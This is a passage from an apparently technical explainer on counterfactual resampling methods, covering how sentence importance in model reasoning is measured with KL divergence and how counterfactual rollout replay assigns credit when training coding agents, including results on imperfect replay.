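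Both sets of continuations have new noise after the sentence, so an irrelevant sentence does not seem to matter just because it comes early. If we kept the greeting in the router example, 66% of runs would succeed, and if we replaced it, 66% would still succeed. Bogdan and colleagues measure the difference between the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σₐ r(a) × log(r(a) / k(a))

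where r(a) is the probability of answer a when the model replaces the sentence, and k(a) is its probability when the sentence stays. The importance is zero if the probabilities are the same.

The importance measure counts only replacements with a different meaning, because a paraphrase is a poor test of whether the idea mattered. In the router example, the answer is right 30% of the time when we keep the choice of memory. If we sample that choice again, the router often picks memory again, so the success rate is 66% and the importance is 0.27. If we count only the runs in which it chooses to search, the success rate is 90% and the importance is 0.79.

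Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had more influence than sentences that did calculations. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, gave the opposite result. A calculation may determine the answer, but replacing that sentence has little effect if the plan already made the calculation almost certain.

A model can also return to an idea after researchers remove the sentence that expressed it. A sentence with low measured importance may therefore contain an idea that the answer depends on. *Thought Branches* (2025) counts how many times researchers must remove an idea to keep it from returning, and also measures the effect of removing it from the whole text.

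These results show how often each answer follows when a sentence is kept or changed. They do not show what the model would have written in the observed run if that sentence had been different. The measured effect also includes everything the sentence led to later.

### How exact does the replay have to be?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use repeated runs to train a coding agent. At up to four points in each run, the program restores the files, has the agent choose a different action and lets it continue. The original action then gets a credit:

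credit = result of the original run − result of the alternative run

where a result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the router chose memory and the alternative is to search. If the original answer was wrong and the alternative is right, the choice of memory gets −1. If the original was right and the alternative is wrong, it gets +1. Over all runs in which the router chose memory, the average credit is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. A single credit depends heavily on luck, but the average correctly shows that searching is better.

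With the same training time on the same hardware, agents trained this way solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 36.7% for a standard method that uses only the final result. This is good evidence that the average credits are useful for training, but it does not show that any single credit is correct for its run.

In a shorter experiment, Li and colleagues also tested imperfect replay by replacing the outputs of some replayed steps with outputs drawn from earlier reruns of the same steps.

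| Replayed steps affected | Solved, one alternative per decision | Solved, two alternatives averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

The standard method reached 33.4% in this experiment, so the advantage shrank but did not disappear. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the longer experiments, the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Li and colleagues warn that averaging more alternatives would not help if the replay were wrong in the same direction every time.

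If 5% of outputs are replaced, a 20-step replay would contain at least one replacement 64% of the time. Training can tolerate this because it averages over thousands of runs and the errors partly cancel out. An operator who wants to know whether one run would have succeeded can't average the errors away, so a single wrong output could reverse the answer.
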